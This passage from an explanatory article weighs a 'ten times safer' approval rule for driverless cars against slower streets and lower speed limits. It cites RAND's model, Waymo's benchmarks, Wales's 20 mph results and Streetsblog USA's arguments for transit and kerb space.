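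The second part is hard to prove. To show that its cars were no worse in snow, for example, a company would need to drive about 9 million miles in snow without injuring a pedestrian, based on the rule of three and Waymo's benchmark for pedestrian injuries. It would need as many miles again for each other condition. It could collect those miles with safety drivers, or rely partly on simulations, which would have all the weaknesses of the Chandler replay.

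The rule's standard, ten times safer, is the same as 90% safer, the strictest standard in RAND's model. That standard leads to more deaths in the model because it delays driverless cars for a long time, so RAND's results are a weaker argument against the rule if the delay would be short. If the best company is already close to the standard, the rule would mainly hold back its weaker competitors. Driverless cars also share software, which strengthens the case for checking their safety first.

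### The case for streets and speeds first

Slower streets also protect people from trucks and from the private cars that robotaxis may never replace, and their benefits don't depend on the growth of a driverless fleet. Wales reduced collisions by an estimated 19% in little more than a year. To match that, driverless cars that are 90% safer would have to do 21% of all driving on the same roads.

Streetsblog USA adds that driverless cars still take up road space and contribute to congestion. It prefers investment in public transport, and cites an estimate by the transport researcher Todd Litman that drivers are killed at 10 times the rate of transit riders.

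The main obstacle to slower streets is politics, not weak evidence. They need public consent, and Wales's lower speed limit may not survive a change of government. The wide, fast roads where most American pedestrians die are also expensive to rebuild, and new signs alone barely slow traffic.

Waymo replies that nobody has to choose between driverless cars and street changes, since private investors pay for its cars and safer streets would make its rides safer too. The doctors' letter also says that driverless cars don't replace other safety work. If street changes cut deaths by 20% and driverless cars cut the remaining deaths by 9%, total deaths would fall by 27%, more than either would achieve alone. The two may also reinforce each other, because a driverless car that obeys a new 20 mph limit slows the human drivers behind it.

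Robotaxis need kerb space to stop, and a city may want the same space for a protected cycle lane. Streetsblog USA lists Waymos parked in bike lanes among the dangers that crash counts miss.
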